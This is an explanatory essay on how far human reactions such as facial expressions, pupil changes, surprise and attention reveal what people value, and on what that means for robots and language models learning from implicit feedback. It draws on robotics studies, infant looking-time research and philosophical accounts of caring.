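# Inferring an agent's values from what it treats as significant or surprising

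## Reactions as evidence of what someone values

Inferring values from reactions means working out what a person cares about from unplanned responses, such as a glance, a frown, a quicker pulse, or a change in the brain's electrical activity. Psychologists have long studied such responses as signs of emotion. More recently, researchers in robotics and machine learning have begun to record them as feedback for training machines, hoping that the machines could learn what people want without making them stop to explain it. How reasonable that hope is depends on how much a reaction reveals about the person.

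Suppose a household robot knocks a cup off a table and its owner flinches. Perhaps the cup mattered to the owner because a friend made it. But a loud crash makes most people flinch, whatever has broken. The owner may also have been surprised because the robot had never made a mistake before, or afraid for a small child playing next to the table. A robot that concludes it must protect this particular cup has learned the right lesson only if the cup was special to the owner. If the owner flinched out of fear for the child, they would gladly give up every cup in the house to keep it from happening again. Several of these explanations can also be true at once.

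Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed the people who ordered from it. They programmed some errors in advance, such as brewing without a coffee capsule, and the robot also made unplanned ones. All but one of the 43 errors drew a visible reaction. People smiled at 60% of the errors, but they also smiled at other times in 62% of the 39 interactions. They grimaced only during errors, but at just nine of them (21%), so a robot that waited for a grimace would have missed about four errors in five. Some people mistook the robot's tight grip on the cup, which its designers had intended, for an error. Three of the seven people who came back for more coffee reacted when an error they had seen before did not happen ("oh it worked this time"). The reactions were good evidence that people had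 noticed something, but much weaker evidence of what they had noticed or whether they welcomed it.

### Values, preferences and rewards

A person's values are the things they care about in a lasting way and would stand by on reflection. The robot's owner values the child's safety in this sense, whereas a wish for quiet during a headache is only a passing want.

Preferences are narrower than values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats them as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Valuing the child's safety is not itself a comparison, but it produces many preferences, such as that the robot move slowly rather than quickly near the child, or that glasses stand on the high shelf rather than the low one. A preference does not show which value produced it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person choosing between a batch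 of wood and a crate of bricks, whose preference depends on whether they want to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. Likewise, the owner may prefer the cup whole rather than broken out of affection for a friend, out of thrift, or because the shards could hurt someone.

A reward is a number. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more. What it adjusts is its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The aim, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, set it out, is to maximise the expected value of

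r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. A designer might give the household robot +1 for each cup it puts away and −5 for each cup it breaks. Nothing in those numbers refers to friends or children, and the robot will treat the gift and a chipped mug alike unless the designer thought to distinguish them. In models of people, the same word stands for a number that expresses how good an outcome is for the person.

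Since designers find it hard to write down good rewards for anything complicated, much current training takes them from human judgments instead. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, outline the usual procedure for language models. People compare answers that a model has written and indicate which they prefer. Engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by giving each answer a number. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards answers with high numbers. (A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, trains on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model.)

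Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The commonest one, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, is called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is how good they expect its outcome to be, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. If β is 1 and two answers differ by 1 in value, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time. Reward learning works backwards from the choices, so when people pick answer A over answer B 73% of the time, the model sets A's reward 1 higher than B's.

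The procedure works only with preferences, so it captures values only if preferences represent them adequately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that they don't, because people construct preferences from values and reasons, which a list of preferences leaves out. Most of the field has nonetheless assumed that preferences can stand in for values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% never define or describe values, while 82% use preferences in their place. Those figures are probably too high for the field as a whole, because the sample consists of papers that cite four influential works, three of which concern training on human preferences or feedback. The annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. Still, it would take a very large correction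 to reverse the finding.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that the problem lies in learning from human feedback itself, which treats every judgment the same way, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. The people who rated answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but the training collapsed their judgments into a single reward. A system that turns the owner's startled reaction into a number does the same thing with less information, because the owner was not trying to answer a question.

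### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgment that someone gives on purpose, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, or a press of a button. Implicit feedback is information about a person's judgment that comes from reactions they did not mean as instruction. For example, a robot's owner gives explicit feedback by telling it "bad", while a startled jump from the owner is implicit feedback.

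Researchers don't all use "implicit" in this way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call it implicit feedback when users of Meta's chatbot press and hold a message to attach a heart. Under the definition just given, the heart is explicit feedback, because the user is deliberately judging the message. Typed complaints and corrections in a chat fall somewhere in between, since users write them to get a better answer, not to grade the last one.

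The main argument for implicit feedback is that people seldom give explicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), which tests mouse movements and webcam recordings of gaze as a substitute, cites a figure of 1 to 3% for the share of users who rate a chatbot's answers. The figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who cite only a company blog post in the sentence where they give it, so it deserves some caution. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages in their own product receive a heart. That share is also tiny, but it counts messages rather than users, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the first figure.

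The few judgments people give may also be unrepresentative. Wang and colleagues report that people who rate answers often hold extreme opinions. Han and colleagues found that hearts are concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and emotional bonding with the chatbot, and that people often use them to end a chat warmly.

Asking for more ratings creates its own problems. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, argue that button presses and preference labels demand mental effort and interrupt the interaction, which matters most when a robot is moving and needs moment-to-moment feedback. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings lower people's satisfaction. People react whether or not anyone is collecting their reactions, so someone who frowns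 when a robot arm reaches for the wrong object does no extra work.

There is some direct evidence that monitoring people's reactions helps a robot notice its errors. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025), 28 people assembled a bench and packed boxes with a robot arm. For half of them, the robot learned of its errors only when they reported one. For the other half, it also monitored their faces and speech, and it paused if more than half of a four-second window of facial movement looked like a response to an error and the arm had been moving within the previous three seconds. The version that used reactions detected errors sooner, and people rated it more highly as a teammate. However, the researchers did not treat a reaction as proof of an error. After each pause the robot asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?", and if the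 person saw no problem, it temporarily became less sensitive to reactions. The question still interrupts the person, but only when the robot has some reason to ask.

Another study also relied on explicit judgments to identify implicit ones. Wang and colleagues trained language models on a collection of 88,920 real conversations, about 12% of which showed a dissatisfied user and 5% a satisfied one. A language model assigned those labels using criteria it had derived from conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down.

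Having many reactions to learn from does not guarantee useful training data either. *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, another analysis of chat logs, reports that training on the content of users' follow-up messages improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Cui and colleagues, who favour learning from reactions, expect them to carry less information than deliberate feedback given over the same amount of time and to be harder to interpret. They propose using reactions alongside explicit teaching, and the evidence so far supports this better than it supports replacing explicit teaching.

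### What the instruments record

Typed messages need no special equipment, but most of the reactions in the cup example do.

- For facial movement, software goes through a video of the face frame by frame and estimates which muscles have moved and how strongly, using a standard set of codes known as facial action units.
- Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record small changes in voltage that come from the activity of large groups of brain cells.
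- Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and measures how much returns, which shows changes in the oxygen carried by blood near the surface of the brain.
- Skin conductance is the ease with which a weak current passes across the skin, usually of the fingers or palm, and it rises when the sweat glands become active.
- A pulse sensor on the finger, wrist or chest times the heartbeats.
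- An infrared camera measures the width of the pupil, which changes with the light in the room as well as with effort and excitement.
- An eye tracker, or less precisely a webcam, estimates the point a person is looking at.

EEG tracks changes within milliseconds, but blood oxygen and skin conductance take seconds to respond. By the time the owner's palms begin to sweat, the cup has landed, the owner has looked for the child, and the robot may have started to sweep up, so the sweating could be a response to any of these events.

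### From a signal to a value

Getting from such a measurement to the owner's values takes several inferences. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) provides most of the structure for them. In its model, the outcome of an event combines with a person's beliefs and desires to cause an emotion, which then causes expressions and actions. The emotion arises through appraisal, the person's evaluation of the event against their expectations and goals. Someone who sees a job offer as helping their career appraises it as good for their goals, and feels happy. The model describes what ordinary people assume about emotions when they make sense of one another. Emotions need not really work that way, though appraisal theories in psychology make a similar claim about the emotions themselves.

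In this model, desires lead to expressions, so an observer has to reason backward from expressions to desires. With the recording instrument and lasting values included, the full inference goes from recorded signal to reaction, then to appraisal of the event, desire, and value. Each of these four steps can fail in its own way. If each were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right only about 41% of the time.

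1. From the signal to the reaction. A clenched jaw can drown out the voltages from the brain, and a phone held in front of the face hides it from the camera, as often happened beside the coffee robot. Cui and colleagues add that some expressions last less than half a second, and that software trained on acted, exaggerated faces can miss them.

2. From the reaction to the appraisal. The system has to work out which event the person reacted to and how they judged it. People react late, or in anticipation, or to somebody walking past. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, as Cui and colleagues point out. The absence of a reaction is ambiguous too: *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a robot broke social norms by design and some people did not perceive this as a failure.

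3. From the appraisal to the desire. An appraisal depends on beliefs as well as desires, and different combinations can produce the same one. The owner who judged the crash to be bad may have wanted to keep the cup, or may have believed that the child was under the table when the child was in fact asleep upstairs. Ong and colleagues use the term reverse appraisal for reasoning back from an emotion to the beliefs and desires behind it.

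4. From the desire to the value. The owner may have wanted the cup whole only because guests were due that evening. Or the owner is terrified of spiders, saw one run out from under the cup, and started at that. The desire to get away from the spider was real and strong, but an owner who thinks the fear silly, and is trying to get over it, would not want the robot to organise the household around it.

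## Surprise: what it shows about expectations and leaves out about values

The owner who flinched at the spider was afraid of spiders, but also hadn't expected to find one under the cup. Surprise is the degree to which an event, good or bad, departs from what a person expected. To use surprise as evidence, researchers have to quantify it, and different formulas can give very different results for the same event.

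### Measuring surprise

The simplest formula depends only on how likely the person thought the event was. Shannon surprise, which takes its name from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is

S(x) = −log₂ P(x)

where P(x) is the probability the person gave to event x beforehand. The unit is the bit. An event the person was certain of has a surprise of 0, an event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability of 0.1 that a neighbour will leave a gift on the doorstep today, and the same probability that a thief will take something from it. Either event would carry 3.3 bits, because what the event is worth does not enter the formula.

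Bayesian surprise measures how far an event shifts the person's beliefs:

D(x) = Σ P(h|x) · log₂ [P(h|x) / P(h)]

The sum runs over the hypotheses h that the person is considering. P(h) is the probability they gave each one before the event, and P(h|x) is the probability they give it afterwards. Statisticians call the sum information gain, or the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old. Suppose one owner is certain that the household robot drops one cup in ten at random. A dropped cup has a Shannon surprise of 3.3 bits for this owner, but it changes no beliefs about the robot, so its Bayesian surprise is 0. A second owner thinks the robot is probably sound and never drops anything, but allows a 20% chance that its gripper is faulty and drops half of what it picks up. This owner also gives a dropped cup a probability of 0.1, so the Shannon surprise is again 3.3 bits.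 But the drop proves that the gripper is faulty, so the Bayesian surprise is 2.3 bits.

Prediction errors bring in how good the outcome is. The signed prediction error is

δ = r − V

where r is the value of the outcome and V is the value the person expected. The unsigned prediction error is |δ|, the same difference without its plus or minus sign. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, give the example of someone who expects £10 and receives £16, for an error of +£6. In the standard model of learning from reward, the person then moves their expectation by a fraction α of the error:

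V_new = V + αδ

With α at 0.5, they will expect £13 next time. Once the expectation matches the outcome, the error is 0 and learning stops.

If the gift on the doorstep is worth +10 and the theft −10, and nothing happens on the remaining 80% of days, the expected value is 0. The gift then has a signed error of +10 and the theft −10, while both have an unsigned error of 10. Of the four measures, only the signed error tells the gift from the theft. Even so, it can be a poor guide to how good an outcome is:

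| Event | Expected value | Outcome | Signed error | Unsigned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected gift | 0 | +10 | +10 | 10 |
| Unexpected theft | 0 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Loss known in advance | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss smaller than feared | −20 | −10 | +10 | 10 |

A loss the person fully expected produces no error, though it leaves them worse off by the same amount as the theft. Someone who feared losing 20 and lost 10 has the same signed error as someone who received the gift. An observer must add the expectation back to the error to recover the outcome's value (r = δ + V), and cannot get V from the reaction alone.

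Something similar happens in the brain. Diederen and Fletcher describe experiments on macaques in which cells that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning, fired more when the animals received juice they had not expected. When a visual signal announced the juice beforehand, the cells fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped. A recording made only at the moment of delivery would suggest that the trained monkeys no longer cared about juice, but the response to the signal shows that they did. (Researchers dispute whether the response that EEG picks up from the human scalp after an error also carries a sign.)

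### Does surprise reveal values?

How surprised someone is by an event does not show how much they care about it or whether it pleases them. Someone who sees hail in July may be very surprised but not care at all if they have no garden, no car and nowhere to go. A woman whose father has been dying for months may feel no surprise when the hospital calls, though his death matters more to her than anything else that year. A man who is sure he failed an interview will be astonished to get the job, but he might have been equally astonished to lose the one he already had.

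The same separation is possible in a laboratory. In *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* (2020), Rawls, Miskovic and colleagues had people press a button as fast as they could when a square appeared. On some trials people lost 5, 10 or 20 points for a slow press, which reduced their pay, and on others nothing was at stake. The program adjusted the time limit so that people succeeded on about two-thirds of trials. A miss therefore had a surprise of about 1.6 bits, whether people lost 20 points or none.

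People form expectations even about things that don't matter to them, so a person's surprise at something does not by itself show that they care about it. In an experiment reported in *Pupil dilation offers a time-window on prediction error* (Colizoli, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2026), people watched letters appear on squares in shades of green while looking out for numbers and for other colours. The pairing of letters with shades had no bearing on this task. When the researchers later asked whether particular letters and shades had usually gone together, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

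What surprise does reveal is a prediction: the person thought something else was more likely. It reveals values as well if the person predicts that things will go as they want. The Boltzmann formula makes this condition exact if it describes how the owner expects the robot to choose:

P(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Z

Here U(a) is the value of action a to the owner, a positive β now measures how strongly the owner trusts the robot to choose well, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking natural logarithms gives the surprise:

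−ln P(a) = ln Z − β · U(a)

Since Z and β are the same for every action, surprise falls as value rises, so ranking the robot's actions from least to most surprising also ranks them from best to worst. This may be a fair approximation for a robot that usually does its job, but it leaves no room for a pleasant surprise, because the most surprising action is always the worst one. An owner who expects the robot to get things wrong reverses the order, as some of the coffee robot's returning customers did when its success surprised them. If a robot fails often enough, its owner can come to expect failure and no longer be surprised by it.

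### What the pupil shows

The pupil is one of the easier places to look for surprise, because an ordinary eye tracker can measure its width. Colizoli and colleagues asked whether it responds only to how unexpected an event is, or also to whether the event proves the person wrong. In one of the two experiments they analysed, 24 people saw a square or a diamond and guessed whether a striped patch would then tilt left or right. Each shape came before one tilt 80% of the time and the other 20%, and people could tell from the patch whether they had guessed correctly. In the other experiment, the one with letters and shades of green, 47 participants judged whether a letter and a colour matched, then heard a tone indicating whether they were right.

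The researchers averaged pupil width over an early period (0.75 to 1.25 seconds after the feedback began) and a late one (2.5 to 3 seconds). They reasoned that an unsigned error would make the pupil respond to how rare a pairing was, whether the person had guessed right or wrong. With a signed error, the difference in the pupil's response between right and wrong answers would depend on how common the pairing was.

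In the tilt experiment, the early pupil response looked like an unsigned error. Pupils were wider after rare pairings than after common ones, with no reliable difference between right and wrong guesses. In the late period, they were still wider after rare pairings. About two seconds after the feedback, they also began to be wider after wrong guesses than right ones, but only when the pairing was rare. Pupil width rose with Shannon surprise in both periods.

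In the letter experiment, by contrast, pupil width did not follow Shannon surprise at any point. In the early period, pupils widened by 5.0% after errors and 2.2% after correct answers, and the gap was larger for the more common pairings. By the late period the difference had reversed, and pupils were slightly narrower after errors. Bayesian surprise had an early effect in both experiments. The more an event should have changed people's beliefs, the narrower their pupils were in the tilt experiment and the wider they were in the letter experiment.

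Colizoli and colleagues decline to explain this reversal because the tasks differ in too many ways. For example, the pupil first constricts when a picture appears, but not when a tone sounds. They also cite an earlier experiment with rewards in which pupils measured late were smaller after outcomes worse than expected. A machine that learned from the tilt experiment to treat a wide pupil three seconds after a rare event as a sign of a mistake would tend to get the letter experiment backwards.

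Even with the right calibration for each task, pupil responses would show only that a guess had failed. The feedback in these experiments carried no reward, and a wrong guess is different from an unwanted outcome. For example, a football fan who predicts that their team will lose is wrong but delighted when it wins.

### Why infants look longer

Infants cannot report what they expected or what they like, so psychologists often measure how long infants look at things. In violation-of-expectation studies, researchers treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* gives the example of a ball that rolls off the edge of a table and hovers in midair. Infants look at it longer than at a ball that stops before the edge, which suggests that they expect objects to fall. In preference studies, researchers show infants two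 things side by side and treat longer looking at one as a sign that the infant likes it.

Both readings appear in research on whether infants judge others by how they behave. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants of 6 and 10 months a character trying to climb a hill. A helper pushed the climber up and a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, the infants tended to reach for the helper. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer, which suggests that they both liked helping and disliked hindering. The researchers later went back to videos of 11 of the younger infants and found that 10 had looked longer at the helper before reaching for it, so in this case longer looking went with liking.

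The 2007 study also tested expectations. According to the journalist Begley in *the wisdom of babies*, the climber approached the helper and then the hinderer. The 10-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer, and the researchers concluded that this surprised them. The 6-month-olds did not show this difference. If that conclusion is right, the surprise did reveal something about values, but they were the climber's values. The older infants expected the climber to avoid the character that had pushed it down the hill. This kind of test does not show which character the infants themselves liked.

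The two readings can even conflict. In an experiment in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, infants watched one character help another push a boulder uphill while a third pushed it back down. Later, both the helper and the hinderer helped the same character get past a wall. Infants looked longer when the former hinderer helped, presumably because they had not expected it to. An infant who likes helpers and expects them to keep helping should therefore look longer at the helper in a preference test and longer at the hinderer in this one.

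*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) treats longer looking as a sign of preference in one experiment and of surprise in the next. In the first of these, 24 infants watched a puppet bear that kept losing its ball, one rabbit that gave it back and another that ran off with it. The two rabbits then appeared together while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" Infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. The researchers took this as a preference. The next experiment, with 48 infants, tested whether they were surprised when a rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite. Their looking rose from 9.6 to 11.1 seconds, but this was not reliably more than the change for a rabbit that stayed consistent, so the researchers found no good evidence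 of surprise.

The researchers could interpret the looking times this way because they had designed the scenes. A side-by-side display lets an infant compare the rabbits, while how long an infant keeps watching after an event may depend on whether the infant expected it. Looking times alone would not distinguish the two. A machine watching someone in a kitchen can measure looking times, but it has no designed scene to help it interpret them.

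Even a careful design may not show why an infant looks longer. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, let 6-month-olds grow used to an object and then either showed them a new one or secretly switched the object for another. Looking time rose in both cases, so it could not distinguish a response to a new object from a response to a violated expectation. Paulus (2022) argues that the violation-of-expectation method depends on so many doubtful assumptions that infant psychology should abandon it. The researchers behind ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant studies across many laboratories, do not go that far, but McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, acknowledge that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that their tasks rarely show which.

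The original finding that infants reach for the helper has not replicated well. Reaching had seemed to offer a check on the preference reading, since an infant who reaches for a toy probably wants it. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, exactly the number expected by chance. ManyBabies then ran a much larger test in 37 laboratories, which Lucca and colleagues report in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). About 49% of the infants who watched the climber chose the helper, again no different from chance.

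McMillan and colleagues say it is hard to know whether that failure reflects the infants, the method or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Woo and colleagues point out that pooled estimates that include failed replications still show a preference for helpers. The large study probably deserves more weight than a pool of small ones, because small studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. The large study tested reaching, so it does not refute the looking result from the bear and the rabbits, but it weakens the case for interpreting that result as liking, which rested partly on looking and reaching results agreeing.

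McMillan and colleagues warn that many infant measures give inconsistent results when researchers test the same child twice. A difference in average looking time can show that a group of infants distinguishes two characters, but it may be little evidence of what any one infant likes.

Recording a second reaction can help. In Dunn and Bremner's experiment, infants looked towards another person more often after the secret switch than after the new object, a difference that did not show up in total looking time. *Amazed or Amused (2026)* describes earlier findings that infants smile and laugh at some odd but possible things that people do, whereas they usually look longer at impossible physical events. Unlike looking time alone, a laugh gives some indication of whether the surprise was welcome.

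## Significance: what attention shows about caring

The infants in these experiments watched a few puppets for a few minutes, but attention can reveal much more over a longer period. A man who cares about his garden checks the sky when the forecast mentions frost, spots greenfly on the roses before his guests do, and asks about the tomatoes when he phones home on holiday. None of these would prove much alone, but together they would convince most people that the garden matters to him.

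Salience is a thing's power to draw attention, for whatever reason. Significance is how much it bears on what a person cares about, and it is only one source of salience. A gardener looks up at both a frost warning and a car alarm. The warning is significant to him, but the alarm is not unless it is coming from his car.

### From noticing to valuing

Many philosophers think valuing something takes more than believing it to be good. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, describes valuing as a combination of attitudes. Someone who values a friendship normally believes it is valuable, is prone to a range of emotions about it, feels those emotions are deserved, and treats facts about it as reasons to act. Frankfurt (1982), in *The importance of what we care about*, holds that people who care about something make themselves vulnerable, because they lose when it suffers and gain when it thrives.

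Helm (2009) gives attention a larger role in *Emotions and Motivation*. If something matters to a person, or has "import" in Helm's term, part of what that means is that it is worthy of their attention and action. It would make no sense for someone to say that a clean house matters to them if they rarely noticed when it got dirty. They may miss some dirt when busy with something more important, but they must be fairly vigilant in general.

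These accounts support an argument from reactions to values:

1. People who value something tend to notice what happens to it and to have emotions about how it fares.
2. This person has noticed what happens to X, and had such emotions about it, for a long time and in varied circumstances.
3. No other explanation accounts for these reactions as well as the person's valuing X.
4. So the person probably values X.

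If people who value a thing tend to notice it, then someone who never notices it probably doesn't value it. It is harder to conclude that someone values what they do notice, because people also notice things they don't value. Most of the difficulty is in ruling out other explanations for why they noticed.

Scheffler draws a similar inference from imagined reactions. Suppose a woman learned that she would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after her death. Scheffler expects that few people in her position would be indifferent, and infers that people value things other than their own experiences. Her distress would itself be an experience, but Scheffler argues that she would have nothing to be distressed about if the earth's destruction did not matter to her.

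Scheffler admits that guesses about how people would react are unreliable and impossible to verify. Recorded reactions avoid this weakness, but they exist only for things that actually happen, and a person may go for years without anything threatening what they care about most.

Reactions can also reveal concerns that people would not report. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, describes Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players, and is frustrated when Spain scores in the final. He thinks these feelings are appropriate, but if asked, he still denies that football is a worthwhile pursuit. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable, which Scheffler's account does not allow. A record of Rafael's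 evenings would reveal this concern even though a questionnaire about what is worthwhile would miss it.

But perhaps Rafael values the excitement of the tournament rather than football. Kubala suggests watching what he does after the tournament ends. If he keeps following matches and still feels something when his team loses, he probably values football itself. The same method could help a machine decide between two explanations of someone's attention, by waiting for a situation in which they predict different reactions. For example, if a household robot has seen its owner fuss over a cup, but only while guests were in the house, it would have to see how the owner treats the cup on a day without guests.

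### Why a pattern is better evidence than a single reaction

Helm distinguishes the target of an emotion from its focus. When a parent gets angry at their children for tracking mud into the house, the children are the target. The focus is the clean house, which is what the parent cares about and what makes the anger intelligible. A camera and an eye tracker might identify the children as the target, since the parent is probably looking at them, but would not identify the focus. A system that recorded anger at the children could then draw the wrong conclusion about the parent's values.

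Other emotions help identify the focus. If a clean house matters to the parent, they should also worry about getting the floor clean before dinner guests arrive, and be relieved if they manage it or embarrassed if they don't. It would be odd for them to be upset when the children tidied their toys without being asked. According to Helm, feeling one of these emotions commits a person to feeling the others when the situation calls for them. Failing to feel one of them on a single occasion does not matter, but if the parent felt none of the others, the anger would have been about something else.

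In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm uses the same point to answer a worry about emotions that do not really belong to the person who has them. A single emotion could be a stray one. But caring about a goal involves fear when something threatens it, hope when success seems likely, anger at people who get in the way, and frustration after repeated failures. The way these emotions fit together shows that the person cares.

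Several reactions together can be much stronger evidence of caring than one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone cares about X, and that each of six reactions is twice as likely if they do as if they don't. One reaction raises the chance to 18%. All six raise it to 88%, provided that they are independent of one another given whether the person cares. If one bad mood produced all six, they would be little more evidence than a single reaction. Helm's example is so convincing because worry before the guests arrive and relief afterwards are different emotions, and a bad mood would not explain both.

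Helm goes further and claims that being the focus of a rational pattern of emotions and desires, one that would continue in new situations, is what it is for something to matter to a person, rather than just a sign that it does. This looks circular, since emotions are supposed to be responses to what already matters. Helm accepts the circle but denies that it is vicious, because emotions and mattering make sense only together and neither comes first. The pattern is good evidence of caring whether or not Helm is right, so an observer need not settle the dispute.

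Reactions can also show that someone does not yet care about something they have decided to care about. Helm describes Martin, an executive who recognises that his devotion to work is hurting his family and resolves to take more interest in them. For now he feels no great loss at missing their lives and finds spending time at home a chore. A system that learned only from Martin's reactions would correctly infer that he cares about his career, but it would miss that he wants to care more about his family.

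### Attention without caring

Novelty is the easiest rival explanation to rule out, because attention drawn by novelty usually fades. Most people who stare at a new crane on the skyline stop within a few weeks. The gardener still checks his roses after seeing them every summer for twenty years, so novelty doesn't explain his attention.

Advertising also attracts attention by means that have little to do with what people care about. A flashing banner draws the eye because it flashes. Nobody is anxious that the advertiser might take it down, or relieved to find it still there the next morning, so the rest of Helm's pattern is missing. A system that recorded only where people looked would have no way to discover this. (Feeds that rank posts by the attention they receive are harder to interpret, because they also change people's habits.)

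A threat usually involves something the person values, but the person is seldom looking at that thing. A mother who sees a wasp near her baby's pram watches the wasp. Her attention is good evidence that she cares about something nearby, but it does not reliably show what. Some frightening thoughts do not express the person's concerns at all. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, compares obsessional thoughts to muscle spasms because both happen to a person. Someone may be unable to get rid of the thought that the sun is about to explode, yet not believe it.

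Craving is a much more serious problem for the argument because it can produce a pattern of its own. A smoker who is trying to quit notices every open packet, gets anxious when her own is nearly empty, is relieved to find another in a coat pocket, and is angry with the friend who hid it. These emotions have a common focus, they are what one would expect if cigarettes mattered to her, and they will continue tomorrow. By the arithmetic above, an observer should be nearly certain that she values smoking.

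Frankfurt's account of caring explains what is wrong with that conclusion. A person may be willing to act on an idle urge to flick away a crumb, but it would make no difference to them if the urge disappeared. People who care about something want to keep wanting it, and they try to revive the desire if it starts to fade. The gardener would be sorry to lose interest in his roses, while the smoker would be delighted to lose interest in cigarettes.

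Helm objects to other parts of Frankfurt's account. For example, a parent whose child has rejected them may wish to care less, and still care. But Helm answers the problem of craving in a similar way. He says that in people, the pattern includes judgments as well as emotions and desires. If the smoker's judgment consistently goes against her feelings, there may be no clear fact about what matters to her.

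Both answers require information that eye movements do not provide. Other reactions, such as pride after a week without smoking, might reveal some of it, but a machine would have to know that the week without smoking was the relevant event, so it would be easier to ask her.

Psychologists who study reward make a related distinction between wanting and liking. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* uses "wanting" to mean the pull of a cue that a person has learned to associate with a reward, and "liking" to mean the pleasure that the reward gives. A cigarette packet can have a strong pull on a smoker even if she no longer much enjoys cigarettes. Her attention to the packet is then evidence of wanting, but little evidence of pleasure, and even less of what she would stand by on reflection.

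Some things matter to people without their knowing it, and what people attend to does not reveal these things. Frankfurt points out that vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who cared about their health but did not know that vitamins existed. Even a complete record of what the Greeks looked at, worried about and celebrated would have contained nothing about vitamins. A machine designed to help them would have had to combine their concern for health with knowledge of nutrition from another source.

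### Why attention does not separate good from bad

Even when someone pays attention to a thing because they care about it, they may be hoping for it or dreading it. Neuroscientists often use "salience" in a narrower sense to describe this, as value without its sign:

s = |v|

where v is how good or bad something is for the person. Unlike the unsigned prediction error, it does not depend on what the person expected, so a wedding that goes exactly as the couple planned still has enormous salience in this sense.

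*Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes an experiment by Litt and colleagues that separated value from salience by using food that people disliked as well as food that they liked. People in a brain scanner saw pictures of food and indicated whether they would like to eat each item after the scan, on a four-point scale from a strong no to a strong yes. The choices were real, since people did eat afterwards.

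Scoring the four answers from −2 to +2, with no neutral option, shows why the disliked food was essential:

| Answer | Value | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| Strong no | −2 | 2 |
| No | −1 | 1 |
| Yes | +1 | 1 |
| Strong yes | +2 | 2 |

If people give each answer equally often, the correlation between value and salience is 0. But among the foods they would like to eat, the correlation is 1, so no analysis of those foods alone could tell the two apart.

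Litt and colleagues used foods ranging from hated to loved and found that activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, followed value. Activity in other areas, including the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, followed salience, meaning it was stronger for food that people either loved or hated. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in reward, followed both.

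*Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain* (2014) points out that many studies of value had used only rewards, so it was unclear what their signals meant. A learning system could easily make the same mistake. If engineers tested it only on films that people enjoyed at least somewhat, attention might seem to measure enjoyment very well, until they tested it on a film that disgusted viewers but held their attention.

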